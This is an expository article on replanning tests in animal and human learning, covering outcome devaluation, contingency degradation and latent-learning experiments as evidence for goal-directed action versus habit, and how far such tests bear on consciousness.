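# Replanning After a Change of Goals or Contingencies as a Test of Deliberate Choice and a Marker of Consciousness

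## What the replanning test is meant to show

In a replanning test, an animal or a person first learns that an action brings a certain result. The experimenter then changes how much the result is worth, or whether the action still brings it, and watches whether behaviour changes before any new trial and error. Learning theorists have used such tests since the early 1980s to tell deliberate actions from habits. Several researchers also treat passing the test as evidence of consciousness, which is a larger claim and needs a separate argument.

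In the usual example, a rat learns over some days of training that the left lever yields grain and the right lever yields sugar. The experimenter then lets it eat as much grain as it wants in its home cage. Back in the training chamber, the rat can press either lever, but neither delivers food. It typically presses the sugar lever a good deal more than the grain lever. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports an experiment with almost this design, using chocolate pellets instead of sugar. The rats had free access to one food for an hour and then spent five minutes at the levers without reward.

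The test withholds food because a rat that still got grain from the left lever could taste it, find it no longer wanted it, and gradually stop pressing, which would be ordinary trial and error. In an extinction test, where neither lever delivers food, the rat learns nothing about the grain lever that it does not also learn about the sugar lever. The second lever is there because a full rat may simply be sluggish, which would slow both kinds of pressing. To favour sugar, the rat has to combine two facts it learned in different places: the left lever brings grain, and grain is now unappealing.

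A goal is a result that the animal currently wants and acts to get. Grain is a goal for a hungry rat, but not after the rat has eaten. A contingency is the dependence of a result on an action. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, the neuroscientist Balleine expresses it with two probabilities, the probability of the outcome when the animal acts, p(O|A), and when it does not, p(O|noA). If the two are equal, acting makes no difference to the outcome. If p(O|noA) is higher, acting makes the outcome less likely.

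A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers because reward has followed that response in the past. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike, who timed cats escaping from puzzle boxes in the 1890s. On his account, success strengthens the link between the box and the movement that opened it, but success is not part of what the cat learns (Blaisdell, 2008, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). A rat acting from habit would press the grain lever because seeing the lever triggers pressing. Its meal in the home cage would not change that link, so the rat would have no reason to favour either side. A goal-directed action, by contrast, depends on what the animal knows the action will bring about and how much it now values that result.

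Replanning means choosing a new action from existing knowledge after a goal or a contingency has changed, without first relearning by trial and error. The sated rat replans when it turns to the sugar lever. Deliberation is narrower because it requires comparing the expected results of possible actions before choosing one. Counts of lever presses can't show whether the rat compared grain with sugar or considered only the grain lever, found the prospect unappealing and moved to the other side.

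### Two inferences

Concluding from a rat's lever presses that the rat has experiences takes two inferences. The first is that the rat must have drawn on knowledge of what each lever brings, because it changed its choice at once. The second is that a creature that chooses in this way probably has experiences. Either inference can fail while the other holds. The rat might switch levers through some simpler mechanism, in which case the switch would not be evidence of goal-directed control, even if goal-directed control always went with consciousness. Or the rat might be fully goal-directed and have no experiences.

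Early experiments show how easily a simpler mechanism could produce what looks like replanning. In a 1930 study that Blaisdell reviews, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten trials without food, then put food in the goal box on the eleventh. On the twelfth trial the rats made far fewer wrong turns. They seemed to have learned the maze already and to have used that knowledge once there was food to find. But the rats found the new food in the goal box itself, and Blaisdell points out that changing the reward this way could act directly on the link between stimulus and response. Later experimenters therefore changed the food's value somewhere else and gave the animals none during the test.

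A pass also applies only to a particular action at a particular time. Balleine reports that the same lever press is sensitive to value and contingency early in training but becomes insensitive to both after long practice. A rat that fails with a well-practiced response may pass with a newer one, so an experimenter testing whether the species can replan at all has to account for how much training came first.

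### Belief and desire as testable conditions

The best-known philosophical version of the inference from behaviour to process comes from *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, a 1990 paper by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. They asked when a scientist may call an animal's action intentional, in the philosopher's sense that it comes from mental states about something, such as a belief about a lever. They answered that a belief about the action's effect and a desire for that effect must combine rationally to produce the action.

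Each condition can be tested. If the rat presses because it believes that pressing brings grain, pressing should decline once the experimenter breaks the connection between lever and grain. If it presses because it desires grain, pressing should decline once grain loses its appeal. Behaviour that persists after either change does not warrant the intentional description.

Changing the value of an outcome is not enough to show that an animal chooses deliberately. Animals approach signals of food as well as working for food, and a signal may lose its attraction when the food does, even though the animal has no belief about what approaching the signal achieves. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* raises this difficulty for maze experiments, where a rat that seems to be heading for a goal may only be drawn towards cues. Changing the contingency between action and outcome distinguishes pursuit of a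 goal from attraction to cues.

A single animal can also meet one of the two conditions without the other. Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, trained rats to earn two foods with two responses and then swapped which response earned which. In ten of the rats, lesions had disconnected the orbitofrontal cortex from the submedius, a small nucleus of the thalamus. After a filling meal of one food, these rats ate less of it than of the other when offered both, so their desires had shifted normally. Before the swap they had also chosen the correct response, but after it they pressed for the two foods at similar rates. They seem to have lacked a usable belief about which action now brought which food, though Fresno and colleagues allow that more training might have supplied it.

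Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to the criteria, arguing that no experiment can test a hypothesis about belief in isolation, because an investigator can always save it by adjusting some background assumption. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accepted the point and claimed only practical value for their tests. Their own concern was that people attribute beliefs and desires too readily, even to sunflowers turning towards the light. They argued that such talk will not be credible as a description of real mental states until somebody specifies the conditions under which it would be wrong.

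They also had good reason to insist on experimental changes, because evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, where a reflex can look as sensible as a plan. Blaisdell gives the example of a moth that flies into a flame. It appears to seek the flame, but a blind reflex steers it towards light. An observer can tell a reflex from a plan only when the usual relation between act and result no longer holds.

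A failed test is harder to interpret. It may mean that the action was not intentional, or that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give an example of the second problem. Earlier work by Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that rats switched from hunger to thirst adjust their behaviour only if they have previously consumed both the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat has not learned what sugar solution is worth to a thirsty animal, so an experimenter who sees no change in its behaviour could wrongly conclude that it was acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, raise a related worry about human experiments. If a procedure barely lowers the value of the result, people reasonably keep working for it, and the experimenter mistakes this for a habit.

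### Senses of "volitional"

Researchers often call an action that passes both tests "volitional", but the word can suggest far more than the tests establish. Balleine uses it for goal-directed actions, as opposed to reflexes and habits, and identifies these actions by their sensitivity to the contingency between action and outcome and to the outcome's value. *Hierarchical Action Control* treats "volitional", "voluntary" and "goal-directed" as competing names for one kind of action, which it defines by the same two sensitivities.

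This definition does not mention consciousness. To apply it, an experimenter needs to know how often the rat presses, what its presses have earned and which food it will now eat. Balleine adds that goal-directed control is effortful and draws on cognitive and emotional resources, but these claims about how the process works are not part of the definition, and a rat can pass the test without showing any sign of effort. Some learning theorists also use "voluntary" more broadly. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* divides voluntary behaviour into habits and goal-directed actions.

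In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, the neuroscientist Haggard (2019) describes volition as a capacity for endogenous action, meaning action that arises from within and is not a direct response to an outside trigger. He notes that a person who doubles up from a sudden abdominal pain has not acted volitionally, even though the pain comes from inside the body, while voting in an election seems highly volitional despite depending on many outside facts. Haggard suggests that a volitional action draws together many sources of information over a long period, so that no single trigger stands out. He lists goal-directedness and conscious experience among the other features of volition and holds that no one feature is necessary, but that several together may be sufficient.

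The sated rat meets this standard fairly well, since its choice reflects days of training and a meal in another cage. But the two senses can differ. Some laboratory studies of volition ask people to move whenever they feel the urge, for no reason and no reward. Such a movement is endogenous, and the person feels it as their own, but the test used in the lever experiments can't be applied to it because there is no reward to devalue.

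In everyday speech, a volitional act is one that somebody consciously wills. A sleepwalker is unaware of walking, and a person who sneezes is aware of the sneeze but did not choose it; few people would call either act voluntary. Haggard reports that the traditional view makes awareness necessary for volition. He contrasts this with the view, common in neuroscience, that activity in the brain's motor pathways produces the feeling of willing, and that this feeling does not cause the action. Roskies (2010), in *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?*, finds no single agreed concept of volition and sorts the research into work on initiating actions, forming intentions, deciding, exercising control, and the feeling of agency.

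Whether goal-directed control and conscious experience go together has to be settled by evidence. A careless argument might say that the rat's action is volitional because it passes the tests, and that the rat is therefore conscious because volitional acts are consciously willed. This argument changes the meaning of "volitional" halfway through. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* objects to a similar assumption, that goal-directed actions must be intentional and non-automatic while habits must be unintentional and automatic.

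### Consciousness and its markers

"Conscious" is also ambiguous. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to taste the sugar or feel full. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The philosopher Ned Block made the distinction standard in the 1990s. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) is about phenomenal consciousness, which it defines by its experiential, sensory nature. The definition covers dreaming and mental imagery as well as perception.

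Replanning bears more directly on access consciousness. The sated rat's knowledge that the left lever brings grain was available to guide its choice, which is part of what access consciousness requires. But that information might have been available only for guiding lever presses, and a rat cannot report it. Inferring phenomenal consciousness takes a further step. Pennartz and colleagues count goal-directed behaviour in favour of consciousness, but they concede that neither knowing what an action causes nor anticipating the value of its result strictly requires experience.

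Researchers speak of markers, or indicators, of consciousness rather than proofs. A marker is an observable trait that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness without settling whether it is present. Pennartz and colleagues note that we can only infer another being's experience, even when that being is human.

A marker is stronger evidence of consciousness the more often conscious creatures show it relative to creatures without consciousness. Suppose, for illustration, that conscious creatures were four times as likely to pass a replanning test. Seeing a rat pass should then move someone who began at even odds that rats are conscious to 80 per cent, and someone who began at 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. Nobody can find the real ratio by counting, because that would require already knowing which creatures are conscious. Researchers have to estimate it from theories of what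 consciousness does and from people, who can report at least some of what they experience.

Failing the test is weak evidence that consciousness is absent. Pennartz and colleagues observe that experience continues during dreams and passive watching, when a person makes no overt decisions. More directly, Balleine and his collaborators found that people with schizophrenia had a severe deficit in adjusting their actions when an outcome lost its value. These people could still describe the immediate relation between their actions and the consequences as well as anyone, and no one would doubt that they were conscious.

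## Changing the value of the goal

Outcome devaluation is the most common replanning test. After an animal has learned to earn an outcome, the experimenter lowers the outcome's value without changing the link between action and outcome. The sated rat that turns from grain to sugar is an example. Each step of the procedure rules out an alternative explanation for what the animal does next.

### The procedure and its controls

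In training, the animal learns which food each action earns. Usually half the animals earn grain on the left and sugar on the right, and the other half earn the reverse. Otherwise, a preference for one side of the chamber could look like a response to the change in value.

The experimenter then devalues one food by satiety or by illness. Satiety works immediately, as *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* notes, but hunger returns, so the test has to follow soon after the meal. For illness, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food and then injects the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several pairings the rat avoids the food, and the aversion outlasts the nausea.

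Both treatments take place away from the lever. If the rat fell ill just after pressing, the illness could punish the pressing itself, and the rat would press less even if it knew nothing about what the lever delivers. Experimenters who use illness also need a comparison group that receives the same injections but does not learn to associate them with the food, because the injections alone might reduce pressing by leaving the rats unwell or wary.

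The lever delivers no pellets during the test, which is called an extinction test, so the rat cannot learn by trial and error. If the lever still delivered pellets that now disgusted the rat, even a pure habit would weaken, and the result would look like replanning. But every rat gradually stops pressing when no pellets come, so the test has to be short.

Finally, the experimenter offers the animal the food itself. If the animal still eats it eagerly, the devaluation has failed, and continued pressing is not evidence of habit.

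### Experiments with rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, obtained the first clear positive result. In two experiments, hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then paired the earned food with illness for some rats and the free food with illness for others, so all the rats had been ill and had learned to dislike a food. In the extinction test, rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food. A habit could not explain the difference, because both groups had the same history of rewarded pressing.

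In 1982 Adams reported the effect of longer training. Some of his rats made 100 rewarded presses before he devalued the food, and others made 500. After the devaluation, the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less, while those that had made 500 kept pressing at about the rate of rats that still liked the food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the theory that grew from such results, in which repetition gradually shifts control of an action from a goal-directed system to a habit system.

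If a rat that has lost its appetite presses its only lever less, an experimenter can't fully rule out that the rat is merely sluggish. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla addressed this in 1985 by giving each rat two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sucrose. The rats then ate their fill of one of the foods during an hour of free access. In an extinction test where they could choose between the lever and the chain, they performed the action that had earned that food less than the other action.

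Later experiments showed how specific the effect can be. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats on two levers that delivered foods differing in only one taste, and satiety still shifted the rats' choice. Raising the value of a reward also changes behaviour. In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to earn drinks with different minor flavours, and the experimenter then paired one flavour with sugar. The rats then did more of whatever had earned that flavour, which neither sickness nor fullness could explain.

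The effect of long training has been less consistent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points to many experiments in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice, including one in which rats had two actions and two foods. De Wit and colleagues cite evidence that rats remain goal-directed if they can choose between responses during training. Rats also form habits more readily when a press earns food only after some time has passed than when they must make a set number of presses. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a rat's well-practised action is a habit.

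### Brain regions that change the result

Damage to some parts of a rat's brain can make its actions insensitive to devaluation, and switching off another part can restore the sensitivity. Balleine reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area of the frontal lobe, keep responding as if the value of the food had not changed. So do rats with damage to the mediodorsal thalamus or to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region that receives signals from the prelimbic cortex. These structures are closely connected, and Balleine and his colleagues proposed that together they form the circuit that encodes goal-directed actions. The prelimbic cortex is active early, while the rat is learning the action, and this learning depends on its signals to the striatum.

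The dorsolateral striatum, a neighbouring region, supports habits. After long training, a rat normally presses the lever regardless of the food's value. When experimenters temporarily inactivate its dorsolateral striatum, its pressing depends on the food's value again. The rat must have kept its knowledge of what the lever brings, even though that knowledge had stopped guiding its behaviour. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum instead makes an action habitual immediately. Balleine takes these results to mean that the goal-directed and habitual processes run all the time and compete to control the response.

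A rat that presses a lever from habit soon returns to goal-directed control if pressing is punished with something noxious, but it does so much more slowly if its dorsomedial striatum is damaged or inactive. Balleine compares the switch back to goal-directed control to what happens when a driver who has been cruising without much thought sees a police car in the mirror.

Other regions seem to supply the value of the food. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, note that devaluation has its usual effect only if the basolateral amygdala is working, and that a rat needs its nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, to choose between two levers by the current value of their foods. A rat could therefore fail the test because it can't use the foods' values to choose, even if it knows which lever brings which food.

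The lesion results support using the devaluation test to infer the process behind a rat's behaviour. Two rats may press a lever in the same way for different reasons, and the test detects a difference that corresponds to different circuits in the brain. Lever presses alone could not have established this, because a rat might fail the test through either strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

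### Trying to produce habits in people

Human versions of the test follow the same steps. In the satiety version, people press keys to earn two snacks, eat one of them until they want no more, and then return to the keys for a few minutes without earning anything. The slips-of-action task changes the value of the reward through instructions instead. People learn which key to press for each of several pictures, and each correct press earns a particular coin. The experimenter then tells them that some of the coins now subtract points. The pictures appear in quick succession, and people must respond only to those that lead to coins still worth having. Pressing for any other coin counts as a slip. People see no feedback during this stage, but they know that their score still counts.

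Healthy people usually pass this test, and making them fail it through practice has proved difficult. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so with 31 people who pressed buttons for snacks while lying in a brain scanner. After eating their fill of one snack, people with one day of training pressed less for it, while those with three days of training kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, but none succeeded. Two of the experiments were close copies of Tricomi's.

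| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid mild shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Slips of action, with coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
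| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the experimenters devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. People then responded 74 per cent less to the signal for that wrist and only 2 per cent less to the signal for the other. Longer training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closer to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against an effect.

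In the Amsterdam experiment, people with three days of training agreed more strongly than people with one day that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as sensitive to devaluation. This was one of four items on automaticity, and the overall score did not differ reliably between the groups. Even so, the result suggests that an action can come to feel more automatic while remaining goal-directed.

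In *Determining the effects of training duration*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), including Tricomi and Balleine, repeated the snack experiment across several laboratories. According to a summary by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, the planned analysis found that people reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by similar amounts after one day of training and after three. An unplanned analysis grouped people by how much they had adjusted, and in both conditions most had hardly adjusted at all. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit, which left little for further training to add. In 2023 Rani Gera and colleagues ran the experiment in a scanner, in case the stress of scanning had helped to produce Tricomi's result. They found the same pattern and explained it in the same way.

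Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubted that these people had formed habits. People who have eaten enough crisps know that nobody will make them eat the ones they earn, and they may keep pressing because they want some for later, are bored, or think that a high score is the point of the experiment. To rule these motives out, the researchers replaced snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and after training announced that one of the two would now reduce a person's earnings. Of 107 students, 71 were in the group that adjusted strongly, and most of the others adjusted to some extent. Longer training again did not produce habits, as the strongly adjusting group included 40 of the 52 students with three days of training, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day.

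The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued picture as less unpleasant. The correlation between adjustment and the effectiveness of the devaluation was 0.32, compared with 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably accounts for only part of the failure to adjust. People may also think more about what they are doing when told of a loss than when given a filling snack. But if one day were enough to form a strong habit, it would be hard to explain why so many people adjusted after one day once money was at stake.

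The method of grouping people was also flawed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the analysis had classed some students as insensitive to the devalued picture's value even though they never pressed for it during the test. These students had pressed so little in training that their pressing could hardly fall.

### Time pressure and longer practice

People may form habits in these experiments and then override them. Someone who isn't rushed has time to remember that the snack is no longer appealing. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this idea by controlling how long people had to prepare each response. Participants practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols and then had to learn new keys for some of them. When they had little time to prepare, those with more practice were more likely to press the old key, but this effect disappeared when they had more time.

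*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern in people who switched between two sets of learned responses. Heavily trained people favoured the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds.

These experiments changed which response was correct, not the value of an outcome. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of change directly. Everyone received the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in total, and then took a test that gave them between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One group of 28 people had to give new responses to some of the pictures. Their rate of old responses fell by about 19 percentage points once they had more than half a second to prepare, and by about 28 points at the longest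 preparation times.

Another group of 29 had to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value. Even with the shortest preparation times, they held back on about 83 per cent of the relevant trials, and extra time did not reduce their slips. People in a hurry tend to miss responses of every kind, which can hide slips. When Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, control improved with more preparation time, but far less than in the other group. Everyone had trained for six days, so the experiment can't show whether practice caused the remaining slips. The best laboratory evidence for habits in people still comes from tests in which they must replace one response with another, rather than from outcome devaluation.

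Some researchers think that laboratory training is too brief. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a method that produces habits through training, and attributes earlier failures partly to unfamiliar surroundings and to practice concentrated in a few sessions. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but their habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Stale popcorn is a devalued outcome, though unlike the rats, the people in the cinema could taste it as they ate.

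### What a failure can mean

An animal or person that keeps working for a devalued outcome may be acting from habit. Several other explanations are possible, and behaviour in the test alone often can't show which is correct.

A person may fail to adjust to a devaluation because they have forgotten what the action earns. When Rafei and colleagues tested people's knowledge of which outcome went with which picture, average scores fell from 93 per cent at the start of training to 79 per cent six days later, although people had by then practised the correct responses hundreds of times. Those who remembered the outcomes less well also tended to adjust less to the devaluation, but this relation was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded two people who had not followed the instructions. Long practice could therefore cause failures either by strengthening a habit or by giving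 people little reason to keep the outcome in mind. Rafei and colleagues corrected people's mistakes before the test, a sensible precaution that is not possible with a rat.

The outcome may also still be worth having. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept responding for cigarettes. The smokers knew that the craving would return and that they could keep what they earned, so continuing to work for cigarettes was reasonable and goal-directed.

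Someone who no longer wants crisps may also see no reason to make the effort to stop, because pressing a key takes so little effort. The money version of the test gives people a reason to stop. A group average can hide such differences between people, so Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking the devaluation for each person.

Finally, goal-directed control may be weak even though the habit is no stronger than usual. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the failures found in clinical groups. They cite two studies in which people who planned more in a separate decision task also adjusted better after devaluation. How much people relied on simple trial-and-error learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. If so, the human test mostly measures goal-directed control and reveals little about the strength of habits.

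Habit and goal can also contribute to the same response. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, model a choice as a race in which preference for each possible response builds up until one reaches a threshold. Habit sets the starting point, P(0) = θH, where H is the strength of the habit for each response and θ is a scaling factor. The agent then considers one goal at a time, such as food or rest, and preference for each response grows according to how well it serves that goal. Devaluing the food makes the agent less likely to consider food as a goal.

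Suppose, as a simplified example, that the threshold is 10 and each moment of considering a goal adds 2 to the response that serves it. If habit starts pressing at 8 and resting at 0, one thought of food is enough to trigger a press, while it takes five thoughts of rest to trigger resting. If habit instead starts pressing at 2, a press takes four thoughts of food, and an animal that has eaten its fill will probably rest. The animal weighs its goals in the same way in both cases, but in the first, habit starts pressing so close to the threshold that the animal usually presses before its goals can make a difference.

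Failing the test is therefore good evidence of habit only if the experimenter has shown that the animal remembers the outcome, no longer wants it and has some reason to stop. Passing is much less open to doubt on these grounds, because forgetting the outcome, still wanting it or having no reason to stop would not lead an animal to reduce only the action whose outcome has lost its value.

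## Changing what an action brings about

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's action depends on how much it wants the result. The experimenter can also leave the food as attractive as before but arrange things so that pressing the lever no longer affects whether the animal gets it. An animal that presses because it knows what pressing does should then stop.

### Measuring the difference an action makes

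The standard measure of contingency, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses, is

ΔP = p(O|A) − p(O|no A)

where O is the result and A is the action. It runs from 1, when the result always follows the action and never comes without it, down to −1, when the result always comes unless the animal acts.

Suppose an experimenter divides ten minutes into 60 periods, and a rat presses the lever in 30 of them. At first a press brings a pellet half the time, and no pellet comes without a press. The rat gets about 15 pellets, and ΔP is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The experimenter then adds free pellets in half of the periods without a press. A pellet still follows a press half the time, but ΔP is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The rat gets about 30 pellets, and would get about as many if it never pressed.

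This procedure is called contingency degradation. On Thorndike's account, a habit lasts as long as reward keeps following the response, and here reward follows pressing as often as it did before. The free pellets should therefore not weaken a habit.

In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) studied 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. The apparatus set the chance of water second by second, with one probability if the rat pressed during that second and another if it did not. This kept the contingency from depending on the rat's own pace. If free water had arrived at intervals, a rat that pressed quickly would often have received it just after a press, and a slow rat seldom would have. The rats pressed less when water became as likely without a press as with one.

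In an omission schedule, acting cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. If food arrives in half of the periods without a press and never after a press, ΔP is −0.5. Balleine cites a 1971 experiment by Davis and Bitterman as evidence that responding falls even faster under omission than when the action makes no difference. Omission is a weaker test for habit than degradation, because food no longer follows the response and so even a habit would fade. It is more useful for detecting attraction to a signal, since an animal that touches a lever only because the lever goes with food may keep touching it despite losing the food each time.

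### Degrading one action and sparing another

A rat may press the lever less after free food for reasons unrelated to contingency, such as being full or busy elsewhere. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recount that when B. F. Skinner gave pigeons five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing, nearly every bird developed some stereotyped activity. Skinner thought the food had strengthened whatever movement it happened to follow. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, gave pigeons frequent free food and mostly saw activity directed at the wall that held the food hopper, such as stepping from side to side and bumping with the breast. Whatever the explanation, free food can produce behaviour that leaves less time for pressing the lever.

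*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes a 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which each rat pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then delivered one of these foods freely, so that it was equally likely whether or not the rat performed the action that earned it. The rats performed that action less but kept performing the other. If fullness or trips to the food tray had caused the drop, both actions should have declined.

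*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used a schedule in which the first press in each second had a 1-in-20 chance of earning that lever's own pellet, grain or chocolate. Each second without a press had a 1-in-20 chance of bringing a free pellet. If the free pellets were grain, they were grain in sessions with either lever. Neither lever then increased the total number of pellets, and pressing raised the chance only of chocolate (ΔP was 0.05, compared with 0 for grain). A rat that gives up the grain lever and keeps pressing for chocolate must have learned something about which food each lever brings.

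Free grain might also make the rat tired of grain in particular, which would lower the grain's value, much as a devaluation meal does. Testing the next day, after the rat's appetite has recovered, avoids this. *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood* describes such a test, with both responses available for ten minutes and no food given. In experiments with monkeys, *Controlling one's world* controls for fullness by also giving free juice in the comparison sessions, but a different kind from the one the monkey is working for.

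The social isolation experiment has its own weakness. During degradation, pellets arrived at the rate the animal had earned earlier, regardless of its responses. Only about 7 per cent of the pellets happened to come within two seconds of a response, so the response lost most of the reward that used to follow it, and a habit would have weakened too. Hammond's kind of schedule avoids this problem.

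The chamber itself can also compete with the action as a predictor of food. According to *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, the rat must distinguish how likely food is after the action in that place from how likely it is in that place anyway. Free grain teaches the rat to expect grain in the chamber, so it learns little more from pressing. The same account explains an experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues delayed the food after each press. Rats failed to learn with a delay of 64 seconds unless they had already spent time in the chamber without a lever or food. Presumably these rats had learned to expect nothing from the chamber, so it competed less with the press.

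Training rats on two actions does not rule out this sort of competition, because free grain would link the chamber to grain and not to chocolate. But the competition weakens a link between an action and a particular food, which a pure habit lacks. Selective degradation is therefore good evidence that rats know what their actions bring, although it does not show that they reason about causes.

Degradation also takes time. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* describes ten days of it, during which both actions still earned their usual foods. A change that develops over ten days of experience counts in favour of goal-directed control, because simple strengthening by reward would not teach the rat that food will come whether or not it acts, but the change is not replanning in the strict sense.

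### People's judgements of cause

Experimenters can ask people what they think an action does. Shanks and Dickinson (1991), in *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, had 28 people press a computer's space bar, which could make a triangle flash on the screen. The triangle could also flash by itself. Each person did four two-minute problems. Within each problem, the computer used one fixed probability of a flash for seconds with a press and one for seconds without.

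Twelve people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly pressing caused the flashes. The other 16 played for points, gaining three for every flash and losing one for every press. A press in a given second was therefore worth, on average, 3ΔP − 1 points more than waiting.

| Chance of a flash with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Average gain from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.25 points |
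| 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 points |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | −1 point |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | −1 point |

When the chance of a flash after a press was held at 0.875, ratings and pressing both declined as flashes without a press became more common. Both declines were statistically significant between a ΔP of 0.75 and 0.375, but not between 0.375 and zero.

The people who gave ratings did not reliably change how often they pressed, although they faced nearly the same contingencies. They had no points to earn, and they needed to try both pressing and waiting to judge what the bar did. This fits Heyes and Dickinson's account, in which a belief about an action produces behaviour only when combined with a desire.

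Shanks and Dickinson used separate groups because asking people for ratings might have prompted them to think about causes. But the people playing for points had already been told that pressing would lose points if the triangle tended to flash by itself. The experiment therefore shows that people can act on such a causal belief, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

In a second experiment, Shanks and Dickinson delayed the flash by up to four seconds. Ratings and pressing again fell together, even though pressing still caused the flash. ΔP does not depend on delay, so people cannot be relying on it alone.

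The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder found that people's knowledge of what their actions caused could be inconsistent with how they behaved after contingency degradation. Balleine reports that in young people with major depression, causal judgements themselves were relatively insensitive to a changed contingency.

### New routes to food

In a maze, an experimenter can change where a path leads or close it. In Tolman and Honzik's 1930 experiment, one group of rats found no food in the maze until the eleventh day. The experiment is an example of latent learning, which does not show until there is a use for it. Of two comparison groups, one always found food at the end of the maze and the other never did (Ormrod, 2008). Each rat ran once a day. The rats that never found food improved somewhat, but much less than those that always did. By the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze,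 the late-fed rats were doing as well as those that had always found food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data.

Some of Tolman's mazes had doors that stopped the rats from retracing their steps. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that latent learning occurred with or without these doors, but that the way rats explored a maze beforehand affected how fast they later learned to find the reward.

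However, Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats found their food in the maze. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt avoided this problem with a Y-shaped maze that had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days, they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, twice a day to each side. They then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial afterwards, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty rats right. Neither food nor water had been much of a reward during training, so habit is an unlikely explanation. The rats could still have been drawn towards cues associated with food or water.

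Tolman and Honzik also tested rats with blocked paths. A short, a middle and a long path led to the food, and the short and middle paths joined before reaching it. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) simulated a version of this experiment in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*. In their version, all the paths are open on the first day. For the next 13 days, a block closes the short path before the junction, and the rat learns to turn back and take the middle path. On day 15, the block is beyond the junction and closes both the short and middle paths.

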